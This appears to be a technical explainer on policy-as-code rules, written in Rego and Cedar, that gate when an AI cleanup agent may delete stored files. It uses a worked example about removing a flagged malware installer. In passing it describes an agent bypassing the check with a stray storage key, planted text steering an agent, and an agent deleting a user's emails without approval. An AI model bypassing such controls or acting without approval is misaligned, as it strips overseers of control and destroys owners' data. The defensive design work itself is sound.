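# Policy-as-code rules that let AI agents delete data only under verified conditions

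## What a conditional deletion permission is

A conditional deletion permission is a rule that allows a deletion only after a program has verified specified facts about the target, the requester and the circumstances. The need for such rules has grown with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and calls software tools on its own. Companies use these agents to clean up computer systems, which includes removing malicious files and exposed credentials. A mistaken deletion can be impossible to undo, so a common precaution is a deny-list of commands or operations that the system always refuses. However, a deny-list also blocks deletions that would make the system safer.

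In the running example, a software company keeps its installers in a bucket, a cloud storage container that holds numbered versions of each file. A malware scanner has flagged version 7 of `installer-4.2.zip`. A cleanup agent reads the alert and asks to delete that version. The bucket also holds `installer-4.1.zip`, a harmless file that customers still download.

### One request under two rules

Under a blanket deny-list, the request fails immediately because "delete" is on the list. The malware stays in the bucket, where customers can still download it, until someone with broader permissions finds time to remove it. Because no data has been lost, a log that counts only blocked deletions will record the episode as a success.

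A conditional rule can allow or refuse the same deletion request, depending on the facts when the request is made. The program evaluating the rule checks whether the scanner flagged this exact version of the file. It may also check that a usable backup exists or that a ticket authorises the removal. If the required facts hold, the program allows the deletion. If the same agent asks a minute later to delete `installer-4.1.zip`, the program refuses because no scanner result lists that file.

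A published example policy for remediation agents contains such a ban. It is written in Rego, the language of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent, and sorts an agent's proposed repairs into automatic approval, human approval and denial. Outside production, the policy automatically approves a repair if confidence in it is high and a rollback is available. In production, a person has to approve it. But the policy denies every action of type `delete_resource`, and a comment above that denial reads "no path to allow". Both kinds of approval apply only where no denial does. The request for version 7 would therefore fail even in a test environment, and even if the diagnosis were certain, the backup worked and an engineer were waiting to approve it.

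This policy is instructive because it is already conditional for everything except deletion. It takes confidence and rollback as inputs, which are close to the facts a careful deletion rule would use, but they make no difference for deletions. Its automatic approval does not check the type of action, so an agent that proposed to overwrite the installer with an empty file, under some other action name, could get approval based on the same inputs. The policy is a teaching example and not a record of what companies run, but both weaknesses come from banning an operation by its name.

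### Deciding by attributes

A rule that lets an agent delete one file but not the one beside it must distinguish between the two. Older forms of access control do this badly. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two of them. An access control list names the identities that may use an object, and someone must edit it whenever circumstances change. A role, such as "manager", gives everyone who holds it the same fixed set of privileges. With a role called "cleanup agent", the company can let the agent delete all installers or none.

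Attribute-based access control decides each request when it arrives, by comparing the current attributes of everything involved with the rule. For the request about version 7, the parts are these:

- The subject is whoever makes the request, here the cleanup agent. Its attributes might include its identity, the team that runs it and the person for whom it is working.
- The object is version 7 of `installer-4.2.zip`. Its attributes include the bucket, the version number and the scanner's result.
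- The operation is the deletion of that one version.
- Environment conditions are facts that depend on neither subject nor object, such as the time of day or the current threat level.

The scheme already covers software agents. Hu and colleagues allow the subject to be a "non-person entity" such as an autonomous service, but they require every operation a computer performs to be on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to perform it.

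The decision depends on attribute values, so nobody has to rewrite the rule when the facts change. If the scanner flags `installer-4.1.zip` tomorrow, the rule that protected the file today will permit its deletion. This also makes the rule vulnerable, because anyone who can alter an attribute can alter the decision. Hu and colleagues note that object attributes may need protection against changes made to satisfy an access request. An agent with write access to file labels could make such changes.

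### The policy engine and the enforcement point

Two separate components handle the request. The policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent or Cedar from Amazon Web Services (AWS), evaluates the request against the rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point holds back the deletion until the engine has decided, then carries out the decision. In older literature, these are the "policy decision point" and the "policy enforcement point".

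```
   cleanup agent
        |
        |  (1) delete installer-4.2.zip, version 7
        v
+-------------------+   (2) request    +---------------+
| enforcement point | ---------------> | policy engine | <--- rules
|                   | <--------------- |               |
+-------------------+   (4) decision   +---------------+
        |                                      ^
        |  (5) only if the decision            |  (3) evidence
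        |      is "permit"                     |
        v                               scanner results,
  storage bucket                        backup records, tickets
```

In step 3, the engine relies on evidence instead of searching the installer for malware itself. Evidence is a statement that a condition holds, such as a scanner result, a backup record or the status of a ticket. A condition's issuer is the system or person whose evidence the rule accepts for that condition. The scanner is the issuer for the condition "this version is malicious", so the rule should not accept the agent's own report that the file looks malicious.

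The split existed before the standards body OASIS issued the first version of XACML, an access control language, in February 2003. XACML made the split part of a standard policy language, and its specification describes a request following much the same path in fourteen steps. Cloud providers later built similar access control systems, in which their own enforcement code checks rules on every request.

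The main benefit of separating the decision to allow a deletion from its enforcement is that engineers can manage the rules separately from application code. They write the rules in a formal language, keep them under version control, test them like other software and have a program evaluate them, a practice known as policy as code. One rule can then apply at several enforcement points, such as the storage service and an administrator's console, and engineers can check what it currently permits without searching through application code. The drawback is that the rules depend on the enforcement points. Even a well-written rule is useless if the storage service goes ahead with a deletion that the policy engine denied.

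Designs for AI agents use variations of this arrangement. In *AgentCap* (2026), a policy engine first checks the agent, the proposed tool call and the session. The agent then presents a token with its call, and a gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the server that runs the tool. The token carries the policy engine's decision to the gateway, so the agent can hold the token but cannot act on it alone.

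### Default deny

A conditional permission makes sense only under default deny, where every request fails unless a rule allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made this a design principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that access decisions should rest on permission rather than exclusion, and credited the idea to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. They called the opposite approach, a deny-list that names what to refuse and lets everything else through, "the wrong psychological base for secure system design". Whoever writes a deny-list has to think of every operation that destroys data, which is the problem seen with the overwritten installer.

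In AWS, a request fails unless a policy explicitly allows it, and an explicit denial overrides an explicit allowance (AWS, 2025). AWS exempts the root user of an account, who has full access, so this default would not restrict an agent that runs with root credentials. Cedar also requires at least one applicable permit for a request to succeed, according to a syntax summary in *RAISE* (2026), a study of language models that write Cedar policies.

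AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* distinguishes two kinds of refusal. An implicit denial occurs when no rule applies to the request, and an explicit denial occurs when a rule forbids it. A new permission overrides an implicit denial but not an explicit one. If a company adds a conditional rule for deleting flagged malware but leaves "deny all deletions" in force, the agent still cannot delete version 7. The company must remove or narrow the ban before the conditional rule has any effect.

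Default deny also blocks deletion when evidence is missing. In XACML, a rule can be not applicable, or indeterminate if an error occurs, and the enforcement point grants access only if the final decision is a permit. If the scanner's results are unavailable for an hour, the engine cannot confirm that version 7 is malicious, and the file stays. This protects `installer-4.1.zip` from mistaken deletion but also leaves the malware in place.

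### False denials, wrong permits and bypasses

Judging whether a rule has gone wrong requires a standard outside the rule. The standard here is legitimacy, and a deletion is legitimate if the data's owner would approve it knowing all the relevant facts. A deletion that meets the rule's conditions is not necessarily legitimate, because the evidence for those conditions can be wrong.

A false denial is a refusal of a legitimate deletion. The deny-list produces one for every legitimate deletion it covers, including the deletion of version 7 from the bucket. A conditional rule also produces false denials, but in narrower circumstances, such as when the scanner is offline or when the backup exists but its record has not yet arrived.

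A wrong permit is a decision by the rule to allow a deletion that is not legitimate. Suppose the rule requires only that the scanner has flagged something in the bucket, and the agent misreads the alert and asks to delete `installer-4.1.zip`. The condition holds, so the rule allows the agent to delete a harmless file. A well-written rule can also issue a wrong permit. If the scanner raised a false alarm about version 7, every condition may hold even though the owner would have kept the file had they known the alarm was false.

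A bypass is a deletion that takes effect without being checked against the rule. For example, the agent might find a storage key in a configuration file and call the storage service directly. This is a bypass whichever file the agent deletes. The owner may be glad that version 7 is gone, but that deletion was not checked, and deleting `installer-4.1.zip` with the same key would not have been checked either. A bypass violates the principle of complete mediation, which the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* take from Saltzer and Schroeder: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

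There are three reasons to count wrong permits and bypasses separately, even though both can result in the loss of a file that should have been kept.

- They leave different traces. A wrong permit appears in the engine's decision log, where a reviewer can later judge it against the facts. A bypass does not appear there at all. To find one, somebody has to compare the storage service's own record of deletions with the permits in the decision log and look for deletions that have no match.
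- They call for different repairs. Better conditions or better evidence will reduce wrong permits. They do nothing about a stray storage key, for which the remedy is to take the key away or to move the enforcement point to where the key is used.
- A merged figure distorts the comparison between rules. A ban that truly covers every deletion issues no wrong permits, by construction, and the stray key works just as well under the ban as under a conditional rule. Deletions made with the key say something about where the check sits and nothing about which rule is better.

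Bypasses are also the easier of the two to miss. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that errors that open unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use seldom involves trying those paths. So a month without a known bypass is weak evidence that none is possible.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not such a rule

Instead of building a policy system, a company could write the conditions into the agent's prompt, such as "delete only files that the scanner has flagged and that have a backup." This is roughly the right policy, but it is what Hu and colleagues call a natural-language policy, which may be ambiguous and may not be directly usable by an access control mechanism. For example, it doesn't specify whether a flag on version 6 of a file covers version 7, or whether a backup from last year is sufficient. They distinguish this from a digital policy, which compiles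 into something a machine can execute.

Tighter wording in the prompt would help with that, but it would leave the larger problem that the model proposing a deletion also decides whether it is allowed. *Policy-as-Code for Agents*, an opinion piece without measurements, calls the prompt "interpreted, not enforced". It adds that a refusal by the model and a refusal by a policy look alike in a transcript, but the model might answer differently after an update or a cleverly worded request, while the policy's refusal leaves a record of the rule and the inputs behind it. This objection doesn't depend on how often models disobey their prompts, because even a model that had never done so would give the company no independent check on the next deletion.

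The text a model reads can also sway its judgement. *AgentCap* assumes that untrusted content may steer the agent, so its policy can reject a payment recipient found only in a document the agent read and accept one named in the user's own task. Similarly, the bucket could contain a text file stating that `installer-4.1.zip` is also infected. A model would weigh that claim with the other text it read, but the file could not affect a conditional rule that accepts malware findings only from the scanner.

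Some systems fall in between. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), the runtime blocks any call that changes data until facts confirmed by other tools show that the tool's prerequisites are met, so enforcement happens outside the agent. However, a second model following written instructions seems to decide whether to allow the call. One of those instructions is not to withhold authorisation because of conditions the model has only inferred. A policy engine doesn't need this instruction because it checks only the conditions written in the rule.

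A rule can still start in plain language. According to *Policy-as-Code for Agents*, the policy feature that AWS shipped in March 2026 for its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, can translate natural-language statements into Cedar and then check every tool call against the result at a gateway. The company's sentence about flagged files and backups could be the input, and engineers could review and test the resulting policy before any agent asks to delete version 7. The translation also needs checking, because the model's version of the rule may treat last year's backup in a way the company never intended.

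## Deciding which conditions to require and how to combine them

The rule for the company's bucket can use three conditions: a hazard match, a backup and a ticket. Each checks something different, and any of them can be met without the others.

A hazard match is a scanner result that flags the exact version the agent wants to delete, which gives the company a reason to delete it. Suppose someone uploads version 7 of `installer-4.2.zip` at noon and the scanner flags it ten minutes later. The nightly backup has not run and nobody has opened a ticket, so the hazard match is the only condition met. Deleting the file would probably be useful, but if the scanner were wrong, the company could not recover it.

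A backup makes a deletion reversible. The company backs up `installer-4.1.zip` every night, but the scanner has not flagged the file and nobody wants it removed, so the backup is the only condition it meets. The company could restore the file after a deletion, but customers could not download it in the meantime.

A ticket records that someone with the authority to approve the deletion has done so. Suppose a product manager orders the removal of `installer-3.0.zip`, an old release that contains no malware and that the company no longer backs up. This deletion meets only the ticket condition, because it has approval but removes no hazard and cannot be undone.

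### How well each condition separates good deletions from bad

For each condition, let p be the chance that it holds for a legitimate deletion and q the chance that it holds for an illegitimate one. A good condition has a high p and a low q. p corresponds to a medical test's sensitivity and q to its false positive rate.

The values below are illustrative and do not come from measurements. A company would have to estimate its own from past requests.

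| Condition | p | q | p ÷ q | Why a legitimate deletion may lack it | Why an illegitimate deletion may have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard match | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | The scanner missed the malware | The scanner raised a false alarm |
| Backup | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | The file is newer than the last backup | The company backs up most of what it wants to keep |
| Ticket | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | Nobody has opened one yet | Someone approved the wrong file |

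The values of q are also valid only if the agent cannot produce the evidence itself. If an agent could approve its own tickets, the ticket's q would move towards 1.

### Three ways to combine the conditions

A rule can require all the conditions, accept any one of them, or mix the two approaches. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the formulas for combining medical tests in these ways. The simple versions assume independence. For deletion rules, this means that knowing one condition holds does not change the chance that another does, both among legitimate deletions and among illegitimate ones.

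The mixed rule in this example permits a deletion if there is a hazard match and a backup, or if there is a ticket. With the illustrative values, the calculations are:

```
Require all three
  false denials   1 - (0.95 x 0.90 x 0.80) = 1 - 0.684   = 31.6%
  wrong permits   0.02 x 0.60 x 0.05       = 0.0006      = 0.06%

Accept any one
  false denials   0.05 x 0.10 x 0.20       = 0.001       = 0.1%
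  wrong permits   1 - (0.98 x 0.40 x 0.95) = 1 - 0.3724  = 62.8%

Hazard and backup, or ticket
  false denials   (1 - 0.95 x 0.90) x 0.20 = 0.145 x 0.20      = 2.9%
  wrong permits   1 - (1 - 0.02 x 0.60) x 0.95 = 1 - 0.9386    = 6.1%
```

The false denial rate applies to legitimate requests and the wrong permit rate to illegitimate ones, so the number of errors depends on how many of each the agent makes. Suppose it makes 1,000 requests, of which 900 are legitimate. Requiring all three conditions blocks about 284 legitimate deletions and will probably permit no illegitimate ones. Accepting any one condition blocks about one legitimate deletion and permits about 63 illegitimate ones. The mixed rule blocks 26 legitimate deletions and permits 6 illegitimate ones.

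*PolicyGuide* requires every stated prerequisite, a strict approach that suits an agent whose requests are often wrong. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* reaches the equivalent conclusion for medicine, where requiring several positive results is attractive when the disease is rare, and accepting any one positive result when it is common.

The backup condition causes nearly all the damage under the "any" rule. On its own, it would permit 60% of illegitimate deletions, because companies back up most of the data they should keep. Its ratio p ÷ q is only 1.5, meaning that backups are 1.5 times as common among legitimate deletions as among illegitimate ones, so a backup is weak evidence that a deletion is legitimate. It is still worth requiring alongside a hazard match, because it limits the harm if the scanner was wrong.

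Deletions that have a ticket account for 5 percentage points of the mixed rule's 6.1% wrong permits. A stricter variant would always require a hazard match plus either a backup or a ticket. Under the same assumptions, it gives 6.9% false denials and 1.2% wrong permits. However, it could never permit deleting `installer-3.0.zip`, which is harmless but unwanted. The company in the running example regularly withdraws old releases, so it keeps the mixed rule and has to be careful about which tickets it accepts.

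### When the conditions are not independent

Suppose the company's ticket system automatically opens and approves a ticket whenever the scanner raises an alarm. Every false alarm then comes with a ticket, so an illegitimate deletion has both a hazard match and a ticket 2% of the time, not the 0.1% you would get by multiplying 0.02 by 0.05. If the backup condition remains independent, the rule that requires all three conditions wrongly permits 1.2% of illegitimate deletions instead of 0.06%, a twentyfold increase, even if the ticket's overall q stays at 0.05. Correct alarms bring tickets too, so the ticket's p rises from 0.80 to at least 0.95.

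When conditions tend to hold together, the effect on errors depends on whether a rule requires all of them or accepts any one. If they hold together among illegitimate deletions, an "all" rule issues more wrong permits than it would if the conditions were independent, and an "any" rule issues fewer. Among legitimate deletions, the "all" rule produces fewer false denials and the "any" rule produces more. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe this effect for pairs of medical tests in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, and the same reasoning applies to deletions.

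A company that doesn't know the correlation can still calculate the best and worst cases with the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, as Böttcher and colleagues do. The chance that all three conditions hold is between the sum of their individual chances minus 2 and the smallest of those chances. For legitimate deletions, this range is 0.65 to 0.80, so a rule requiring all three conditions would falsely deny between 20% and 35% of them. The chance that at least one condition holds is between the largest individual chance and the sum of all three, capped at 1. Applying these limits in two steps gives the range for the mixed rule.

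| Rule | False denials if independent | Possible range | Wrong permits if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 31.6% | 20–35% | 0.06% | 0–2% |
| Any one | 0.1% | 0–5% | 62.8% | 60–67% |
| Hazard and backup, or ticket | 2.9% | 0–15% | 6.1% | 5–7% |

The "any" rule is inadequate whatever the correlation. The 0.06% figure is the least reliable, since the true value could be more than thirty times as high.

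Evidence suggests that such correlations are common. Böttcher and colleagues found that pairs drawn from nine antibody tests were both positive on infected samples 1.42 times as often, on average, as multiplying their individual rates would predict. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the same problem in checks on AI agents' actions. Two language models acting as judges both missed the same dangerous actions almost five times as often as predicted, while the rate for one of those judges paired with a pattern-matching rule was close to the prediction. Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, so it may understate how often they fail together. A deletion rule should therefore rely on issuers that make different mistakes. For example, a ticket from an engineer who examined the file adds more than a ticket that copies the scanner's alarm.

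### Exclusions

Some facts, such as a legal hold, should block a deletion even if every other condition is met. A legal hold is an instruction to preserve data, for example for a lawsuit, and the storage service can enforce it directly. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, a hold applies to one version of a file and has no expiry date. It stays until a user with the right permission removes it, so the cleanup agent should not have that permission.

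If version 7 is under a hold, a delete request that names the version fails with an "access denied" error, but a request that leaves out the version returns a success code. In the second case, the service adds a delete marker as the current version, and version 7 remains in storage. An agent that checked only the success code would wrongly report that the malware was gone.

A retention duty requires the company to keep data for a set period. AWS can enforce one in governance mode, where users with a special permission can still delete the file early, or in compliance mode, where even the root user can't do so without deleting the whole AWS account. Microsoft's *Examine the principles of retention* states that retention always takes precedence over permanent deletion. If one policy would delete an email after three years and a label retains it for five, the email stays for five. When a hold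 or retention duty covers version 7, the company has to block downloads of the file instead of deleting it.

The rule should also limit the number of objects in a request. Suppose a faulty scanner update flags all 400 installers in the bucket. Each file has a hazard match and a backup, so the mixed rule would permit every deletion, and only the size of the request would suggest that something was wrong. Microsoft's Entra Connect Sync, which copies changes between user directories, has such a limit. By default, the tool stops any export with more than 500 deletions before it deletes anything. Microsoft advises organisations that often need more to raise the limit and leave the protection on.

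A plain count treats every object as equally important. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, a tutorial on checking infrastructure changes, uses a weighted score instead. Deleting a server adds 10 points, deleting an automatically scaling group of servers adds 100, and the policy approves only plans that score below 30, so a plan can delete two servers but not three. Any change to access permissions also prevents approval, whatever the score.

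Limits of this kind can miss a large deletion made in small steps. Microsoft applies the deletion threshold in its Entra provisioning service to each cycle separately, so a deletion spread over several cycles can stay below it. Likewise, an agent that asks to delete one file at a time will never exceed a per-request limit. The rule therefore also needs a count of the agent's recent deletions.

### Referral to a person

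A rule that can only permit or deny must refuse whenever the evidence is incomplete. With a third outcome, referral, the enforcement point holds the request until a person decides. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system for running agents that has these three outcomes, which it calls "allow", "deny" and "prompt". The system checks built-in safety limits and task-specific denials before any rule that could allow the call, and a deletion rule should likewise check its exclusions first. But if no rule matches, the published procedure allows the call unless the tool is marked as needing confirmation, whereas a deletion rule should refuse by default.

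The company must also decide what happens if nobody answers a referral. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), an approved action continues, a rejected one ends, and one that times out either ends or stays on hold. Either timeout option is safe for `installer-4.1.zip` but leaves version 7 in the bucket, so someone has to be on call for malware referrals.

The request for approval has to be kept outside the agent's memory. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts how the agent OpenClaw deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. She attributed the deletions to the agent summarising its conversation history and losing her instruction to wait for approval. If an enforcement point holds the request, the agent still has to wait even if it loses the instruction. The paper also points out that approving an exact shell command does not establish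 which files the command will delete. The reviewer therefore needs a list of the file versions that would be deleted.

In the worked example, the company could refer requests to a reviewer when they have a hazard match but neither a backup nor a ticket. These requests make up 1.9% of legitimate deletions (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20), so referring them would reduce outright false denials from 2.9% to 1.0%. They also make up 0.8% of illegitimate deletions (0.02 × 0.40 × 0.95), so wrong permits would rise from 6.1% to 6.9% if the reviewer approved everything without looking.

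Any count of errors needs to list escalations to a person separately. Yang found that five conclusions reversed depending on whether an escalation counted as stopping a dangerous action.

### The decision table for the bucket

The table applies the mixed rule, the exclusions and referral to the running example. The engine reads the rows from the top and uses the first match. The limit is five versions per request. The infrastructure platform Terrakube uses the same number in one of its reference policies, which pauses for approval when that number is exceeded. If the backup or ticket records are unavailable, the engine treats the answer as "no". It does not treat a missing scanner result as a clean one, because an offline scanner has not cleared the file.

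| Request | Hazard match | Backup | Ticket | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any version under a legal hold or retention duty | Any | Any | Any | Deny |
| More than five versions at once, or too many recent deletions | Any | Any | Any | Refer |
| `installer-3.0.zip`, which the product manager has withdrawn | Any | Any | Yes | Permit |
| Version 7 of `installer-4.2.zip`, after the nightly backup | Yes | Yes | No | Permit |
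| Version 7, before the nightly backup | Yes | No | No | Refer |
| Version 7, while the scanner is offline | Unavailable | Any | No | Refer |
| `installer-4.1.zip`, which customers still download | No | Any | No | Deny |

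## Writing the rule in Rego and in Cedar

Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, can express the bucket's whole decision table in one file. Cedar needs five short policies and sometimes two queries per request, because it can return only "allow" or "deny". In both languages, a carelessly written legal-hold check stops working when the hold record is missing, and the engine then permits the deletion.

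### The rule in Rego

```rego
package deletion

import future.keywords.not

default decision := "deny"

decision := "deny" if {
    not in_scope
} else := "deny" if {
    not cleared
} else := "refer" if {
    not within_limits
} else := "permit" if {
    ticket_valid
} else := "permit" if {
    hazard_match
    backup_usable
} else := "refer" if {
    hazard_match
} else := "refer" if {
    not scanner_answered
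}

in_scope if {
    input.agent == "cleanup-agent"
    input.action == "delete_version"
    input.target.bucket == "installers"
}

cleared if {
    input.target.legal_hold == false
    input.target.retention == false
}

within_limits if {
    input.batch_size in numbers.range(1, 5)
    input.recent_deletions in numbers.range(0, 20)
}

hazard_match if {
    input.scan.verdict == "malicious"
    same_version(input.scan)
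}

backup_usable if {
    input.backup.restorable == true
    same_version(input.backup)
}

ticket_valid if {
    input.ticket.status == "approved"
    same_version(input.ticket)
    input.ticket.expires - input.now > 0
}

scanner_answered if input.scan.verdict in {"malicious", "clean"}

same_version(evidence) if {
    evidence.file == input.target.file
    evidence.version == input.target.version
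}
```

The `package` line names the file so that the enforcement point can query the engine for `data.deletion.decision`. The `import` line changes how `not` handles failures, which matters for holds. The `default` line sets the decision to "deny" when no branch matches. Without it, the result would be undefined, and the policy would not specify how the enforcement point should treat that.

The long `decision` block implements the decision table, with its branches in the same order as the rows. Every line within a pair of braces must hold for that branch to apply. The policy depends on the order of the branches, so it uses `else` to connect them, although Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* recommends using `else` sparingly because it ties rules together. If the branches were separate rules, a flagged file with a backup would match both a "permit" branch and a "refer" branch, and the engine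 would return an error because `decision` would have two values.

The remaining rules define the names used in the table:

- `in_scope` restricts the policy to one agent, one operation and one bucket.
- `cleared` requires the legal hold and the retention duty to be present in the request and false.
- `within_limits` accepts one to five versions per request and up to 20 deletions in the past 24 hours. The 20 is illustrative. The rule checks for membership in a range because Rego ranks null below every number, so an empty count would pass a test such as `<= 5`.
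- `hazard_match` and `backup_usable` each check one piece of evidence and then call `same_version`, which compares its file name and version number with the target's.
- `ticket_valid` checks the approval, the target and the expiry time. It subtracts because Rego also ranks every number below every string. In a direct comparison, an expiry date that arrived as text would never pass, whereas subtracting from text fails and leaves the ticket invalid.
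- `scanner_answered` is true if the scanner returned a verdict of either kind.

The rule takes values such as `restorable` and `approved` as given, so it is only as good as the issuers behind them.

### Evaluating the request for version 7

The enforcement point sends this input the morning after the nightly backup:

```json
{
  "agent": "cleanup-agent",
  "action": "delete_version",
  "target": {
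    "bucket": "installers",
    "file": "installer-4.2.zip",
    "version": 7,
    "legal_hold": false,
    "retention": false
  },
  "batch_size": 1,
  "recent_deletions": 2,
  "now": 1791360000,
  "scan":   {"verdict": "malicious", "file": "installer-4.2.zip", "version": 7},
  "backup": {"restorable": true, "file": "installer-4.2.zip", "version": 7}
}
```

The agent chooses only the operation and the target. The enforcement point identifies the agent and adds the remaining facts. The value of `now` is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 8 a.m. UTC on 7 October 2026. The engine then works through the branches:

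1. The agent, action and bucket all match, so `in_scope` is true and `not in_scope` fails. The engine moves on.
2. Both exclusion fields are present and false, so `cleared` is true and `not cleared` fails.
3. One version and two recent deletions are within the limits, so `not within_limits` fails.
4. The input has no ticket. `input.ticket.status` is therefore undefined, and so is `ticket_valid`.
5. The scan and the backup both name version 7 of the right file, so `hazard_match` and `backup_usable` are true. The decision is "permit", and the engine ignores the remaining branches.

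If the same request arrived before the nightly backup, it would have no `backup` field. Step 5 would fail, the next branch would match on `hazard_match` alone, and the decision would be "refer".

### How a missing field can cancel a legal hold

It would be shorter to write the hold check like this, but it would be unsafe:

```rego
allow if {
    hazard_match
    backup_usable
    not input.target.legal_hold
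}
```

This version works as long as the field is true or false. If the field is missing, perhaps because the lookup failed or a programmer renamed it to `hold`, its value is undefined, and `not` succeeds on an undefined value. The rule then permits deleting a file under a legal hold and reports no error.

The behaviour is deliberate. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* uses it to refuse requests that have no email address. In that example, the input contains `e_mail` instead of `email`, so `not input.email` succeeds and the policy refuses the request. In the hold rule, the same kind of misspelling leads to a lost file.

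A prohibition such as `deny if input.target.legal_hold == true` has the same weakness, because it never applies when the field is missing. Open Policy Agent gives a comparable example from Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers. A rule meant to report container images from untrusted sources had `kinds` where it should have had `kind`. When the input contained two forbidden images, the rule returned an empty list, as it would have for an acceptable input.

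The line `input.target.legal_hold == false` fixes the problem. A comparison with an undefined value is undefined, so `cleared` can be true only if the field exists and is false. The decision block then denies the request if `not cleared` succeeds, which happens when the target is under a legal hold, the lookup fails or the field name is misspelled. Using `not` is safe here because when `not` succeeds, the request is denied.

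The same reasoning applies to the `import` line, which Open Policy Agent introduced in version 1.17.0 and recommends for every policy that uses `not`. The import changes the result when `not` applies to nested function calls. Consider the condition `not on_hold(lookup(input.target))`, where `lookup` queries the storage service. Without the import, a failed lookup makes the whole rule fail, so a rule that permits deletions would not permit this one. With the import, the failed lookup makes `not` succeed, and the same rule could permit the deletion during an outage. The import makes a rule that denies deletions safer, because a failed lookup can then lead to a denial. A company should therefore look for permissions that depend on a negated function call before adding the import to an existing policy. The import does not change the results of the bucket's policy, because each `not` in it applies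 to the name of a rule.

Open Policy Agent can also check a policy against a schema, which describes the fields an input should have. This check reports the `kinds` mistake before the policy runs. However, it does not check requests, so an input without `legal_hold` would still reach the engine. The check is also easy to omit by accident, because the engine ignores schema files named in a policy's annotations unless the command includes the `--schema` option.

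### The rule in Cedar

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids a request. Its scope names the principal (the requester), the action and the resource. Optional `when` and `unless` clauses add conditions.

```cedar
// 1. A valid ticket permits the deletion.
permit (
    principal == Agent::"cleanup-agent",
    action == Action::"deleteVersion",
    resource in Bucket::"installers"
)
when {
    context has ticket &&
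    context.ticket.status == "approved" &&
    context.ticket.target == resource &&
    context.now < context.ticket.expires
};

// 2. A hazard match and a usable backup permit it.
permit (
    principal == Agent::"cleanup-agent",
    action == Action::"deleteVersion",
    resource in Bucket::"installers"
)
when {
    context has scan && context has backup &&
    context.scan.verdict == "malicious" &&
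    context.scan.target == resource &&
    context.backup.restorable &&
    context.backup.target == resource
};

// 3. A hold or retention duty, or an unknown one, forbids it.
forbid (
    principal,
    action in [Action::"deleteVersion", Action::"requestReview"],
    resource
)
unless {
    resource has legalHold && resource.legalHold == false &&
    resource has retention && resource.retention == false
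};

// 4. The agent may not make large or frequent deletions alone.
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"deleteVersion",
    resource
)
unless {
    context has batchSize && context.batchSize <= 5 &&
    context has recentDeletions && context.recentDeletions <= 20
};

// 5. These requests may go to a person.
permit (
    principal == Agent::"cleanup-agent",
    action == Action::"requestReview",
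    resource in Bucket::"installers"
)
when {
    !(context has scan) ||
    (context has scan && context.scan.verdict == "malicious" &&
     context.scan.target == resource) ||
    !(context has batchSize && context.batchSize <= 5 &&
      context has recentDeletions && context.recentDeletions <= 20)
};
```

The resource is one version of one file, for example `FileVersion::"installers/installer-4.2.zip/7"`, so the line `context.scan.target == resource` compares both the file and the version. `context` holds the facts that come with the request, including the time, and `has` tests whether a fact is present.

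The enforcement point first checks with Cedar whether the agent may perform `deleteVersion`. If Cedar denies this, the enforcement point checks `requestReview` and, if Cedar allows that, sends the request to a person. Policy 3 covers both actions, so nobody receives a request to delete a file under a hold.

For version 7, policy 1 is not satisfied because there is no ticket, but policy 2 is satisfied. Policies 3 and 4 do not apply because their `unless` conditions are true, and policy 5 concerns a different action. Cedar returns "allow" and lists policy 2 as the reason.

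The order of the policies does not matter. According to Cedar's documentation, one satisfied `forbid` denies the request no matter how many `permit` policies are satisfied. No `permit` added later can therefore override policy 3.

### How an error can cancel a prohibition

A `forbid` protects the file only if Cedar can evaluate it. If a policy raises an error, Cedar skips it and decides as though it did not exist. This shorter version of policy 3 is therefore unsafe:

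```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"deleteVersion", resource)
when { resource.legalHold };
```

If `legalHold` is missing, reading it raises an error, so Cedar skips the prohibition. Policy 2 still permits the deletion, and the agent deletes the file. The website One Cloud Please shows the same failure in a network policy. It was meant to forbid connections to an administrator's endpoint unless `viaAdminNetwork` was true, but for calls from other networks the application left the field out instead of setting it to false. Cedar allowed the connection and listed the error only in the response's diagnostics.

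Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any policy raises an error, but decided against it because adding one faulty policy to an application running well on 100 could make it refuse everything. Skipping the policy that raised the error is still the only error mode in the source code of Cedar 4.11.0, although the developers debated others, according to a comment there.

A schema catches the unsafe version before anyone deploys it:

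```
entity Agent;
entity Bucket;
entity FileVersion in [Bucket] {
    legalHold?: Bool,
    retention?: Bool
};

type Facts = {
    now: Long,
    batchSize?: Long,
    recentDeletions?: Long,
    scan?: { verdict: String, target: FileVersion },
    backup?: { restorable: Bool, target: FileVersion },
    ticket?: { status: String, target: FileVersion, expires: Long }
};

action deleteVersion, requestReview appliesTo {
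    principal: [Agent],
    resource: [FileVersion],
    context: Facts
};
```

The question marks identify optional fields. Cedar's validator reports any policy that reads an optional field without first checking that it is present, so it would reject `when { resource.legalHold }`. If the schema declared `legalHold` as required, the validator would accept that line, and a failed lookup could still keep the prohibition from applying. Every fact that a lookup might fail to supply should therefore be optional in the schema.

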